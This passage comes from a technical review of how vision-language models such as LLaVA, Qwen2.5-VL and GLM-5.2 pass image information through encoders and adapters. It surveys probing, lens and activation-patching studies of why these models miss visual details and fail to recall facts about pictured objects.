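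Replacing the adapter's three layers with a single matrix changed the share of interpretable tokens by only 0.2 points. The training task mattered much more. When Krojer and colleagues trained an adapter to answer questions about an object's position with only "top" or "bottom", the share fell by 34 points, and the remaining matches were mostly generic words such as "upper" and "background". Unlike this task, captioning trains an adapter to pass on what things are in a form the language model can describe. So the adapter learns at least part of the resemblance to language.

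An interpretable visual token isn't necessarily useful. Systems with the DINOv2 encoder had about as many interpretable tokens as the others, but their captions averaged 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for systems with CLIP or the similar encoder SigLIP. Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether the concepts they found affect the systems' answers.

### A gradient-based lens on GLM-5.2

Lee and colleagues did run such a test on GLM-5.2. They used the Jacobian lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It replaces the logit lens's output vector u with a different vector for each layer:

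v = average of ∂(u · h_final) / ∂h

Here h is the vector at the layer being examined and h_final is the vector at the last layer. The derivative shows how a small change in h would affect the word's final score. Lee and colleagues averaged this derivative over 23 images and used v · h as the word's score.

A small example shows why this can reverse the result. Suppose vectors have only two numbers and the output vector for "dog" is (0, 1). A visual token in an early layer is (1, 0), and the remaining layers rotate it 90 degrees to (0, 1). The logit lens gives the early vector a score of 0 for "dog", although the final vector scores 1. The Jacobian lens accounts for the rotation by comparing the early vector with (1, 0), which the remaining layers turn into the output vector for "dog", and gives a score of 1.

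On photographs of dogs on grass, the logit lens ranked "grass" above "dog" almost everywhere in the early layers, and "dog" began to rank higher on the dog's patches only in the middle of the network. With the Jacobian lens, "dog" ranked higher on those patches from layer 12 of 78, while "grass" still ranked higher on the grass patches. As a control, Lee and colleagues compared "dog" with "cat" on six pictures of each animal. The Jacobian lens distinguished the two animals from the first layer onward. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50, and up to about layer 45 it ranked "dog" above "cat" even on the pictures of cats.

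The Jacobian lens has its own bias because it includes an approximation of everything the later layers do. A high score for "dog" at layer 12 means that one fixed direction in the vectors already distinguishes the dog and that the later layers can turn this direction into the word. It doesn't mean that those layers do nothing.

A linear probe avoids this problem because it doesn't use the language model's later layers. Lee and colleagues trained one on the adapter's output to separate patches of an object from patches of background. It reached an AUC of 0.96, meaning that a random object patch scored higher than a random background patch 96 percent of the time. All 78 layers of the language model raised this by at most 0.03. Separating an object from its background is easier than identifying the object, so the dog-and-cat comparison is more relevant, though it comes from only twelve pictures.

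The same study confirms the older finding that adapter outputs don't resemble isolated words. GLM-5.2's visual tokens had an average similarity of 0.059 to their closest word embeddings, compared with 0.057 for random vectors. A distinction can therefore be easy to extract from the adapter's output even when the output isn't near any word.

To test whether these directions affect the answers, Lee and colleagues added the "cat" direction to the visual tokens of a dog. In at least 22 of 24 trials, "cat" overtook "dog" as the model's preferred answer. Random directions and the output vector for "cat" had almost no effect at the same strength. Adding the "cat" direction to the words of the question also had almost no effect. The model still gave the animal's colour correctly in 11 of 12 trials, so the change was fairly specific to the kind of animal.

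The result may not apply to other language models. Lee and colleagues repeated the tests on three of their Qwen3 systems. These systems named the animals correctly when no directions were added, but the Jacobian lens worked poorly on them, and adding the directions changed at most one answer in 12. The models might form the concept later or represent it in a way that a single averaged direction doesn't capture.

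### What the language model contributes

For everyday objects, the evidence now suggests that the language model doesn't have to form the visual concepts. In GLM-5.2, the difference between a dog and a cat is available in the first layer, and Krojer and colleagues found fitting words at the input of every frozen model they tested. Lee and colleagues argue that concepts arrive from the vision side, but they treat the encoder and adapter as one unit. In Merullo and colleagues' experiments, changing only the encoder's training greatly improved the captions, which suggests that the encoder, rather than the adapter, forms most of the concepts.

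The language model still has to turn these concepts into words. The multimodal neurons and the gradual change in GLM-5.2's vectors are evidence of this. The similarity between GLM-5.2's average visual token and its average text token rises from 0.02 at the input to 0.46 at layer 12 and 0.91 at the last layer.

The language model also helps locate objects. Fan and colleagues changed how LLaVA-1.5's language model processes the image positions and retrained the system for each variant, so its other parts could adapt. In one variant, the image positions could no longer exchange information with one another, but the text could still draw on them. The average score on general picture questions stayed at 58.7, while accuracy at locating a described object fell from 54.0 to 37.2 percent. Removing the other main kind of processing, which handles each image position separately, lowered the scores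 to 57.8 and 50.6. A supplementary table in the paper swaps the labels of these two variants, but the labels in the main table match the discussion and fit the result better, since locating an object would seem to require comparing positions.

The early layers were less important. When the visual tokens skipped the first few layers and entered at layer 5, accuracy at locating objects rose to 56.8 percent and the average over all benchmarks rose from 52.7 to 53.3. When they entered at layer 10, the average fell to 51.3.

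Verma and colleagues' claim about specialised images is harder to settle, because the 2026 studies mostly examined ordinary scenes and objects. Identifying a leaf disease may depend on small differences that the encoder represents only weakly, and the language model may have to combine several signs to name the disease. Still, in their own results the language model left some of the available information unused. After adapter training, the separate classifier scored 0.413 on the visual tokens, while the language model scored only 0.222 on the same tokens.

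## What the adapter loses of the image

Suppose a user asks how many sides the Petřín tower has, and the system answers four instead of eight. The encoder may have given the octagonal tower the same vectors as a square one. If the vectors differed, the adapter may have dropped the difference, or the language model may not have used the shape information in the visual tokens. The wrong answer is the same in each case, but the remedies differ. More adapter training, for example, can't recover a detail that the encoder never captured.

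### Testing one stage at a time

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, told these failures apart by training one linear probe on the encoder's output and another on the adapter's, then comparing both with the system's written answers. If only the encoder's output gives a high score, the adapter is the likely culprit. If both probes do well and the written answers are wrong, the detail reached the language model and went unused. These are their results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, with a text-only language model as the blind control:

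| Task | Encoder probe (%) | Adapter probe (%) | Written answer (%) | Blind control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 90.2 | 8.7 |
| Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.6 | 7.7 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 19.9 | 11.6 |
| Counting up to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | – |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2 | 51.0 | 63.0 | 25.6 |

For birds, accuracy falls by 5 points between the encoder and the adapter, and by another 53 between the adapter and the written answer. The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on labelled birds and dogs, while only 0.17 percent of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data concerned dog breeds. So the visual tokens contain enough information to identify the species, but a language model may need more training to name it. A larger language model closes only part of the gap. In LLaVA-NeXT, a later version, accuracy on dog breeds rose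 from 31.0 to 49.4 percent as the language model grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters, while the probe on the adapter's output stayed near 87 percent.

The last row shows the opposite pattern, which Chandhok and colleagues attribute to the encoder losing information about position. But the written answers beat the probes, as they did in Verma and colleagues' test on skin diseases, so the visual tokens must contain more information than the probes detected. With a 13-billion-parameter language model, the written answers reached 74 percent. These probes also averaged all the vectors of an image, which removes much of the information about position.

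### Pairs of pictures that CLIP confuses

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for encoder failures by finding pairs of images that get similar vectors from CLIP but different ones from DINOv2. They called these CLIP-blind pairs, inspected each one by eye, and wrote questions about the visible difference. A model scored only if it answered correctly for both images, so a model that ignored the images and gave the same answer twice got no credit. All the models they tested, including GPT-4V, had trouble with these simple questions.

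Most open multimodal models at the time used CLIP unchanged, so the encoder was a plausible source of their errors. But when CLIP gives two images similar vectors, an adapter can still enlarge the small difference between them. CLIP also compares images using one vector for each whole image, whereas LLaVA's adapter receives a vector for every patch, so a detail that hardly affects the whole-image vector may be clear in a few patches. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) found that the language model can make up for some of CLIP's weaknesses.

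Some failures that seem to come from the vision encoder also arise after it. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested models on shape puzzles that a five-year-old could solve. On two of the puzzles, linear probes on the encoders of LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5 were right at least 99.47 percent of the time, although the complete systems did poorly.

An encoder may also compute a detail that the adapter never receives, because most LLaVA-style systems use the output of one encoder layer, usually the second to last. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Before Answering*, tried the other layers in two such systems on seven benchmarks. Another layer did better in 13 of the 14 combinations of system and benchmark. The gains were mostly under 2 points, with a maximum of 3.3, and are slightly inflated because the best layer was chosen using the same test questions.

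### Neighbours before and after the adapter

To measure what happens in the adapter itself, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, compared the encoder's output with the visual tokens. They averaged each image's vectors into one and listed its k nearest neighbours in a collection, once with the encoder's vectors and once with the adapter's. The neighbour-overlap ratio for an image x is the fraction of neighbours that both lists share:

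R(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of the Petřín photograph are a radio mast, the Eiffel Tower and a crane before the adapter, and the Eiffel Tower, the crane and a church spire after it. Two of the three are the same, so the ratio is 2/3, or 0.67.

On collections of everyday photographs, 40 to 60 percent of the neighbours changed in LLaVA and in Idefics2, which has a query transformer. In Qwen2.5-VL, which merges patches, nearly 90 percent changed. Li and colleagues then used photographs of 200 bird species to test whether this reordering matters. For each photograph, they checked whether the nearest other photograph showed the same species, and whether any of the nearest five did.

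| Model | Average overlap | Nearest is same species, before → after (%) | One of nearest five is, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.40 | 8.34 → 6.16 | 21.82 → 17.22 |
| Idefics2 | 0.39 | 13.10 → 10.87 | 30.81 → 25.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.08 | 4.23 → 10.65 | 11.74 → 26.44 |

The paper's text puts LLaVA's drop in the last column at 41.4 percent, but its own figures give 21 percent.

Qwen2.5-VL kept the fewest neighbours, but its visual tokens worked more than twice as well as its encoder's output for finding the right species. Its developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the system, so the encoder's raw output didn't have to place similar birds close together as long as the adapter could do so afterwards. LLaVA's encoder, by contrast, was frozen and had already learned to give related images similar vectors.

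An adapter can reorder an image's nearest neighbours without losing information. If one image is at (0, 0) and two others are at (1, 0) and (0, 2), the first image's nearest neighbour is the one at (1, 0). An adapter that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 moves that neighbour to (3, 0), so the image at (0, 2) becomes the nearest. The overlap for k = 1 is then zero, yet dividing the first coordinate by 3 recovers every point exactly. The drop in bird retrieval for LLaVA could have the same cause, because retrieval also depends on distances. Chandhok and colleagues' probes can undo this kind of stretching, and the loss on birds measured with them is 5 points for LLaVA-1.5.

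An adapter that outputs fewer numbers than it receives may have to discard information about the image, unless the encoder's output is redundant. Idefics2's adapter reduces 663,552 numbers per image to 262,144, and Qwen2.5-VL's reduces 737,280 to 516,096. LLaVA's adapter expands 589,824 numbers to about 2.4 million, so it has room to keep everything.

### Rebuilding the encoder's output

Li and colleagues also tried to reverse the adapter by training another network to predict the encoder's vector for each patch from the visual tokens. They used the squared error to measure what the adapter had lost at that patch. Mapping these errors across the image shows which patches were poorly reconstructed.

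They compared these maps with the models' answers to questions that blind and partially sighted people had asked about their own photographs. People had marked the region of each photograph that contains the answer. For example, LLaVA answered 18 to the question "What is the fifth number?" when the correct answer was 8. The patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the largest errors. Across the collection, LLaVA was less accurate when the marked region had large errors, and slightly more accurate when the rest of the image did. Idefics2 was less accurate in both cases, and Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy had no clear relation to the errors.

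The contrast in LLaVA between marked and unmarked regions is the study's best evidence that adapter losses cause wrong answers. But small print is hard both to reconstruct and to answer questions about, so the picture itself could cause both the losses and the wrong answers. The link between reconstruction error and caption quality was also weak. LLaVA's CIDEr score was 0.74 on the quarter of images with the largest reconstruction errors and 0.87 on the quarter with the smallest, but the rank correlation over all images was only −0.08.

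A large error can also mean that the reconstruction network failed, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. This almost certainly happened with Qwen2.5-VL. They had rescaled the vectors to a standard spread, so a network that always predicted the average vector would have a mean squared error of about 1. Qwen2.5-VL's error was 1.069 on all five datasets, so its network learned practically nothing, even though its input was the same visual tokens that had identified birds so well. The choice of network also affected LLaVA's error, which rose from 0.050 to 0.237 when they replaced the perceptron used for reconstruction with a transformer, the type of network they used for the other two models. The errors therefore can't be used to rank the three adapters by how much they lose.

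### Compression as useful filtering

Losing information can be helpful if the language model doesn't need it. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models*, argue that adapters remove redundant detail and keep what matters. They measured how evenly the vectors spread over the available directions, using the Von Neumann entropy:

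H = −Σⱼ λⱼ log λⱼ

Here λⱼ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along direction j. With natural logarithms, H is 0.69 if the squared length is split equally between two directions and 0 if it all lies along one. For 100 photographs, the entropy was 4.84 before the adapter, 2.48 after a trained linear adapter, and 2.04 after a trained two-layer perceptron. Adapters of the same types with random weights left it at 4.82. An entropy of 4.84 is equivalent to about 126 equally used directions, and 2.04 to about 8.

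But entropy has the same weakness as the neighbour ratio. If an adapter makes one of two equal directions ten times as long, H falls from 0.69 to 0.06, although dividing by ten would restore the original. The calculation also doesn't subtract the average vector, so anything all visual tokens share counts as one dominant direction. Trained adapters produce such shared parts, for instance when they push the language model towards a certain style of answer. Some of the drop in entropy may therefore come from an added instruction rather than lost detail.

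Jiang and colleagues offer some more direct evidence for their reading. They gave an adapter extra training that pulled each patch's visual token towards the embeddings of words for what the patch shows. This lowered the entropy further, and after the usual second stage of training, the system was 16 percent better at locating described objects. Stronger compression can therefore accompany better use of the image, though the extra labels may explain the improvement. However, when Liu and colleagues compared encoder layers, they found that layers with higher entropy across images tended to lead to better answers, and that the adapter changed this pattern but did not erase it.

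Common benchmarks are a poor guide to how much an adapter can safely discard. When Lan and Walter (2026) removed a large share of the visual tokens in *Seeing without Looking*, scores on a widely used hallucination benchmark hardly fell. But the model's internal support for the correct answer sometimes weakened even when its answer stayed the same, so a benchmark like this could miss a serious loss of fine detail.

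### Details that arrive but go unused

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared answers extracted directly from an encoder with the whole system's answers. They used four encoders, each joined to the language model Vicuna by an adapter, and describe the encoders and the language model as frozen throughout. Their six tasks test visual perception and require almost no outside knowledge. In the matching tasks, one picture has a marked point and another has four candidate points. To get an answer from the encoder alone, they picked the candidate whose patch vector was most similar to that of the marked point, which required no training. Only the depth task needed a trained module on top of the encoder.

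| Task | CLIP alone (%) | System with CLIP (%) | Same system, blind (%) | DINOv2 alone (%) | System with DINOv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two views | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 | 81.9 | 17.0 |
| Same part of two objects | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 53.6 | 22.5 |
| Parts with the same use | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 | 41.1 | 15.5 |
| Which object is closer | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 88.7 | 65.3 |
| Matching art style | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 | 67.5 | 53.0 |
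| Odd object out in 3D | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 | 59.8 | 31.5 |

With CLIP, the system clearly beat its blind control only on art style. DINOv2 was the better encoder on five of the six tasks, but the complete system gained little or no benefit from this advantage.

Fu and colleagues then applied the same direct comparisons to the adapter's output and to the image positions in each layer of the language model. The scores did not drop much until the last layer, so the adapter hadn't lost the information. The encoder had one advantage over the full system, because the researchers supplied the location of each marked point, whereas the system had to find small labelled dots in the picture before it could compare them. *DepthLM*, a later project on judging distances, identifies pointing to the right pixel as one of the two main obstacles. With visual markers, corrections for differences between cameras,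 and fine-tuning on text answers, its system became about as accurate as specialised vision models without changing the architecture.

Models may also struggle to compare things they have no words for. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models match points, shapes and faces much better when these have familiar names, even when the internal vectors contain enough information to match the nameless ones. A language model can use the name to compare two things it would call "left ear", but it has to use the vectors themselves to compare two unnamed patches of texture.

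To find out which part was holding the system back, Fu and colleagues trained the encoder, the adapter or the language model on 5,000 examples of a task, with 16.7 million trainable weights each time. Training the language model helped most on most tasks. A soft prompt of one to ten vectors, trained on 1,000 examples, brought only small gains. Lee and colleagues taught GLM-5.2 to match points through its adapter, an improvement of 30 points. Since the soft prompt helped so little in Fu and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.2's adapter probably did more than indicate which task to expect. Lee and colleagues' result also means that a frozen language model can use more of the image when its adapter is trained, at least if the model is large.

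*Encoded but Unused* estimates how common such failures are by testing LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL on the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, it uses probes on the language model's layers to check whether the model had located the object and whether the object's image positions favoured the right word. Both were true for 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's.

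Because a probe can be wrong, they also calculated a lower limit on the share of errors in which the evidence is present but unused. Let m be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence for the right answer, and m₋ the same share after they added noise to the object. They assumed that the probe misses evidence at least as often when it is absent as when it is noisy. Then evidence can be absent in at most m/m₋ of the errors. For LLaVA, m is 0.156 and m₋ is about 0.69, so evidence was absent in at most 22.5 percent of errors and present but unused in at least 77.5 percent. For Qwen2.5-VL, the lower limit is 61.0 percent.

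As a check, the researchers forced the language model to attend more to the object's patches. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12 percent of the others. More attention isn't always enough. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that models often attend to the right region and still answer wrongly. The figures apply to simple properties of everyday objects. The remaining errors combine losses in the encoder with losses in the adapter.

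### Poor classification and what fixes it

CLIP alone is much better at naming what is in a picture than systems built on it, as it was on Verma and colleagues' leaf diseases. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, tested ten multimodal models on standard collections. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, LLaVA-1.5 named 22.8 percent of the images correctly, while the CLIP encoder inside it named 74.8 percent correctly.

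Part of the gap between CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 comes from how they were tested. CLIP chose from a list of names, while LLaVA-1.5 had to produce the exact name, so "dog" was wrong for a terrier. When Zhang and colleagues ranked all 1,000 names by the probability LLaVA-1.5 gave them, its accuracy rose to 35.3 percent. Correcting for how probable each name was without the image raised accuracy to 47.6 percent, so the language prior had lowered it by about 12 points.

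A linear probe on the language model's last layer reached 77.1 percent accuracy, compared with 85.2 percent for a linear classifier trained on CLIP's own output, so information lost in the adapter and the language model accounts for at most about 8 points. Zhang and colleagues then trained only LLaVA-1.5's adapter on labelled images, and the accuracy of the written answers rose to 85.7 percent. On images of 196 car models, it rose from 0.0 to 90.4 percent. Neither the encoder nor the language model changed, so the old adapter must have been passing on the differences between cars in a form that the language model couldn't turn into names. Some apparent failures of the language model are therefore failures of the adapter to make a detail usable, even when a probe can detect that detail.

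LLaVA-1.5 failed to name many images because its training data had too few examples of their categories. It correctly named 82.7 percent of images from ImageNet categories that appeared more than 10,000 times in that data, but 3.0 percent of images from categories that appeared fewer than ten times. CLIP's accuracy was unrelated to how often a category appeared in LLaVA's data, so the rare categories weren't simply harder to recognise. Their names may also have been less familiar to the language model, but after training on ImageNet, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was no longer related to how often a category had appeared in its original data. Captions can serve as examples too. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on captions written by GPT-4, which was instructed to include the correct name. LLaVA-1.5's own captions then contained the right name for 92.0 percent of flowers, whereas it had named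 5.9 percent correctly before this training.

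## Why a fact known by name is missed in a picture

A system can name the Petřín tower in a photograph and still place it in France, even though it gives the right country when the name is typed. It has the fact but fails to retrieve it when shown the picture. LLaVA and similar models often make this kind of error. The leading explanation is that a language model normally retrieves facts about a thing in its early layers, but recognises a pictured thing too late for that. This explains part of the problem, but several results don't fit it.

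### How a language model recalls a fact

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions in the input to later ones, and a perceptron then processes each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector at each position. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier research into how these parts work together when a text model recalls a fact.

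Suppose a user types, "Which country is the Petřín Lookout Tower in?" In the early layers, the model combines the pieces of the name into a vector for this tower. The perceptrons at those positions then add facts associated with the tower, such as Prague, 1891 and the Czech Republic, including some the answer doesn't require. In the middle and late layers, attention at the end of the question picks out the requested fact, and the model produces "Czech".

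When the input is a photograph of a tower, no position contains the tower's name. The model has to identify the tower and then retrieve facts about it, which Venhoff and colleagues call a two-hop problem. Each token passes through the layers once, in order. If the model identifies the tower only at layer 20 of 32, the perceptrons in the first few layers have already run without that information. The model can still name the tower, because that takes only the first hop.

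### Measuring the gap

Measuring the second hop alone requires leaving out pictures that the model doesn't recognise. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, using 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos. They asked each model to name the subject of every picture and kept the subjects it named correctly. Then they asked factual questions about those subjects, once with the name and once with only the picture.

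LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3 percent of the questions correctly from the name and 27.6 percent from the picture. A later LLaVA with 34 billion parameters scored 65.6 and 53.4 percent, and Qwen2-VL scored 47.6 and 43.3 percent. When the question was about a pictured person's spouse or parent, a common mistake was to name the pictured person instead, as we would expect if the model had identified the person but not gone on to recall the relative. Pictures occasionally helped by providing extra clues, such as a French team shirt that reveals an athlete's language. These clues make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

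Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, added stricter controls. They kept a question for a given model only if the model passed three checks:

1. It identified the object in the picture.
2. It answered correctly when given both the picture and the name.
3. It failed when given an uninformative picture, such as random pixels, and a question without the name.

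The first check controls for recognition, the second controls for knowledge, and the third is a blind control. Seven models then answered the remaining questions. They averaged 84.70 percent correct when given the name and an uninformative picture, and 42.05 percent when given the real picture without the name.

These two figures aren't comparable with Cohen and colleagues' scores, because the second check favours questions that the model can answer from a name, which raises the first figure, and the third check removes lucky guesses from the second figure. But the lower figure means that even when a model recognised an object and had just shown that it knew the fact, it gave the fact from the picture alone less than half the time.

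The gap was widest on handwritten digits. The models had to do arithmetic on a digit they had already recognised, such as adding 17 to a pictured 5. They were right 31.28 percent of the time, compared with 98.66 percent when the digit was typed. The problem therefore affects arithmetic as well as facts about the world.

### Detecting a failure before the answer

Ashok and colleagues also looked for signs of these failures inside a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. They trained a linear probe on the vector at the last input position after layer 20 to predict whether the model would fail to connect the picture with the fact. The probe's accuracy ranged from 92.55 percent for landmarks to 99.34 percent for digits, compared with 52.80 and 81.46 percent for always predicting the more common outcome.

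On OKVQA, whose questions didn't go through the same controls, the probe's accuracy was only 64.32 percent. The probe may have learned which questions the model gets wrong in the controlled collections, where each question came with five different pictures. A probe trained only on the other collections was still of some use on OKVQA. It let the model answer 66.6 percent of the questions with an error rate of 39.2 percent, compared with 58.0 percent answered and an error rate of 42.1 percent for a method based on the model's confidence.

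A system that could tell why it was about to fail could choose a suitable remedy. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sorted four models' errors by asking further questions. One model placed the Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, in Beijing. It also failed to confirm the palace's name and mistook it for the Forbidden City, so the error came from recognition. In another case, the model recognised a moth but got its native range wrong. For errors like this, Vo and colleagues repeated the question with the name included. A correct answer then indicates that the model had the fact but couldn't use the picture to retrieve it, and a wrong one suggests it didn't have the fact.

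Their probes predicted recognition failures fairly well from the vectors at the image positions, but only weakly distinguished facts the model had but couldn't retrieve from facts it didn't have. Ashok and colleagues' probe didn't need to make this distinction, because their second check had already removed the unknown facts.

### Fourteen models compared with text models

Venhoff and colleagues tested a wider range of systems. They took pictures from Wikipedia, had GPT-4.1 write a factual question about each, and discarded the pictures whose subject a model couldn't name. Each model answered 1,000 of the remaining questions from the picture, and the language model it was built on answered the same questions from the subject's typed name. Models without a separate text version answered from both the picture and the name. In the table, "native" means trained on pictures and text together from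 the start. The last two columns give results from a repeat of the test in which the models wrote out some reasoning first.

| Model | Type | Name (%) | Picture (%) | Name, with reasoning (%) | Picture, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Adapter | 41 | 24 | 45 | 30 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
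| Pixtral-12B | Adapter | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Cross-attention | 36 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Native | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Native | 46 | 46 | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Native | 66 | 63 | 70 | 70 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Native | 75 | 71 | 79 | 77 |
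| GPT-4o | Native | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures. The four LLaVA models and Pixtral-Large lost 11 to 18 points, and the other six lost 2 to 5. With 1,000 questions per model, the smallest of these losses could be due to chance.

The comparison is weaker for the adapter models because most of them changed the language model's weights during training. If LLaVA answers wrongly, that training might have damaged the fact, and LLaVA would have failed with the typed name too. LLaVA-1.5 is also matched less closely, because its language model is Vicuna and Venhoff and colleagues compared it with Llama-2-chat, another model built from the same base. Cohen and colleagues avoided both problems by giving the names and the pictures to the same system, and LLaVA-1.5-7B still lost 17.7 points with pictures. Most of the loss in LLaVA therefore probably comes from replacing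 the name with a picture.

### Whether scale or training closes the gap

Ashok and colleagues conclude that scaling up won't remove the gap, partly because it stayed wide in GPT-4o, which they group under the older name GPT-4V. But Venhoff and colleagues found that GPT-4o lost only 4 points. Since the two studies tested the same model, at least in name, the difference probably comes from the tests.

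Ashok and colleagues removed questions that a model could guess without the picture, but Venhoff and colleagues didn't. A model tends to answer a guessable question the same way whether the subject is named or shown, which narrows the gap between the two conditions. Venhoff and colleagues also asked about specific things with their own Wikipedia articles, such as a particular glacier, while many of Ashok and colleagues' questions concerned general categories, such as roads. One asks which road reaches the North Slope of Alaska, a fact that a photograph of an ordinary road does little to prompt. Some of the errors in Ashok and colleagues' study may therefore reflect awkward questions more than failed recall.

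The studies' results are more consistent on model size. Pixtral-Large has 124 billion parameters and lost 12 points, while Gemma-3-12B lost none, so a large language model isn't enough to close the gap. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the better results to training, since the Gemma models were trained on pictures early and Qwen2.5-VL's multimodal training covered more than 4 trillion tokens. No one has varied the amount of this training while keeping the rest of a model fixed, but training explains the pattern in the table better than size does. By 2025, some heavily trained models had little or no gap on questions about specific, recognisable things.

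### Writing the name first

If late recognition causes the failure, having the model name the pictured object before answering should fix it. Once the model writes "This is the Petřín Lookout Tower", the tokens of that name pass through every layer, so the early perceptrons can add facts to them as they would for a typed name.

For the reasoning columns in the table, Venhoff and colleagues told the models to describe the picture, identify its subject and then work out the answer. Pixtral-Large's gap shrank from 12 points to 1, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 16 to 8. Both of LLaVA-MORE's scores rose by 5 points, so its gap stayed the same. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from pictures fell slightly, which they attribute to less orderly answers.

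Models that reason well seem to benefit most. But this test doesn't isolate the second hop, because reasoning can help in other ways. The models were told to give a longer explanation with pictures than with names, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did 8 points better from pictures than its text model did from names. Ashok and colleagues add that writing everything out takes more computation, and that in a picture with many objects the model may not mention the relevant one.

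### Where recall breaks down inside the model

Venhoff and colleagues also looked for the missing step directly. They added random noise to the input vectors for the subject, either the typed name or the picture, and measured how much the predicted next token changed. They then estimated how much each part of each layer contributed to this change:

a = |G · (h − h′)|

Here h is the output of that part in the normal run and h′ is its output in the noisy run. G is the gradient with respect to h′. The score a is large if replacing h′ with h would bring the prediction much closer to normal.

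In the text models, scores were high in the early layers at the name's positions and in the middle and late layers at the last position. These two places match the two stages of factual recall. In three LLaVA models, scores were high only in the second place. The test used only questions that the models had answered correctly, so LLaVA can sometimes reach a fact without the early step. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both places for pictures, as text models do for names.

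Venhoff and colleagues next supplied LLaVA with the output of the missing step. For each of the three LLaVA models, they chose 100 questions that it got wrong and the text model got right. They recorded the output of the text model's early perceptrons at the typed name and inserted it into the same layers of the LLaVA model. On average this corrected 35 percent of the answers, compared with 16 percent when they inserted it at random positions.

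The 35 percent is probably somewhat high, because the experiment used the text model's answer to choose the position, and the figure comes from the range of layers that worked best. The inserted vectors also came from a model that had seen the name, so they may have carried the tower's identity or the fact itself. The experiment shows that LLaVA can use the early step's output, but it does not show that the step fails because recognition comes late.

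Venhoff and colleagues tested timing more directly by copying LLaVA's own image vectors from later layers back into earlier ones, so that the vectors went through some of the layers twice. This should have helped a good deal if late recognition were the only problem, but it corrected 13 percent of the answers, no better than random insertion. For the 13-billion-parameter model, however, they copied the vectors to layers 13 to 23 of 40, which may already be too late for retrieving facts.

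Cohen and colleagues measured when information about a subject's identity passes from the picture to the words of the prompt. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a picture of one subject to name and, at a chosen layer, replaced the vectors at the image positions with those from a picture of a different subject. The model named the second subject for swaps up to layer 14, and usually named the first only for swaps after about layer 20 of 32. The information therefore passes mainly in the middle layers, after the point where a text model would have retrieved its facts.

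### Too late, or in the wrong form

Late recognition seems to conflict with the finding by Krojer and colleagues that most visual tokens match fitting words as soon as they enter the language model. The findings differ partly because the two studies examined different token positions. Venhoff and colleagues trained probes to identify the pictured object from the vectors at the question's positions in each layer, and in the LLaVA models these probes did badly until the middle layers. Krojer and colleagues examined the image positions. Information can be present in the visual tokens long before it reaches the question's positions.

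A word can fit a picture without identifying its subject, either. "Tower" fits the Petřín photograph, but the answer depends on which tower it is. To test whether the adapter's output already contained the identity, Cohen and colleagues held the vectors at the image positions at their initial values through layer 20, while the text positions could still draw on them. That output was enough for LLaVA-MORE with a SigLIP encoder to name almost half of the subjects it had recognised before, and for a version with CLIP to name more than 30 percent.

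If lateness were the whole problem, the models should have recalled facts about these early subjects nearly as well from pictures as from names. They didn't. Cohen and colleagues compared subjects that the models could name from the vectors of the first few layers with subjects that needed more processing:

| Model | Subjects | Name (%) | Picture (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE with CLIP | Early | 44.2 | 26.0 | 18.2 |
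| LLaVA-MORE with CLIP | Late | 34.7 | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP | Early | 41.7 | 23.4 | 18.3 |
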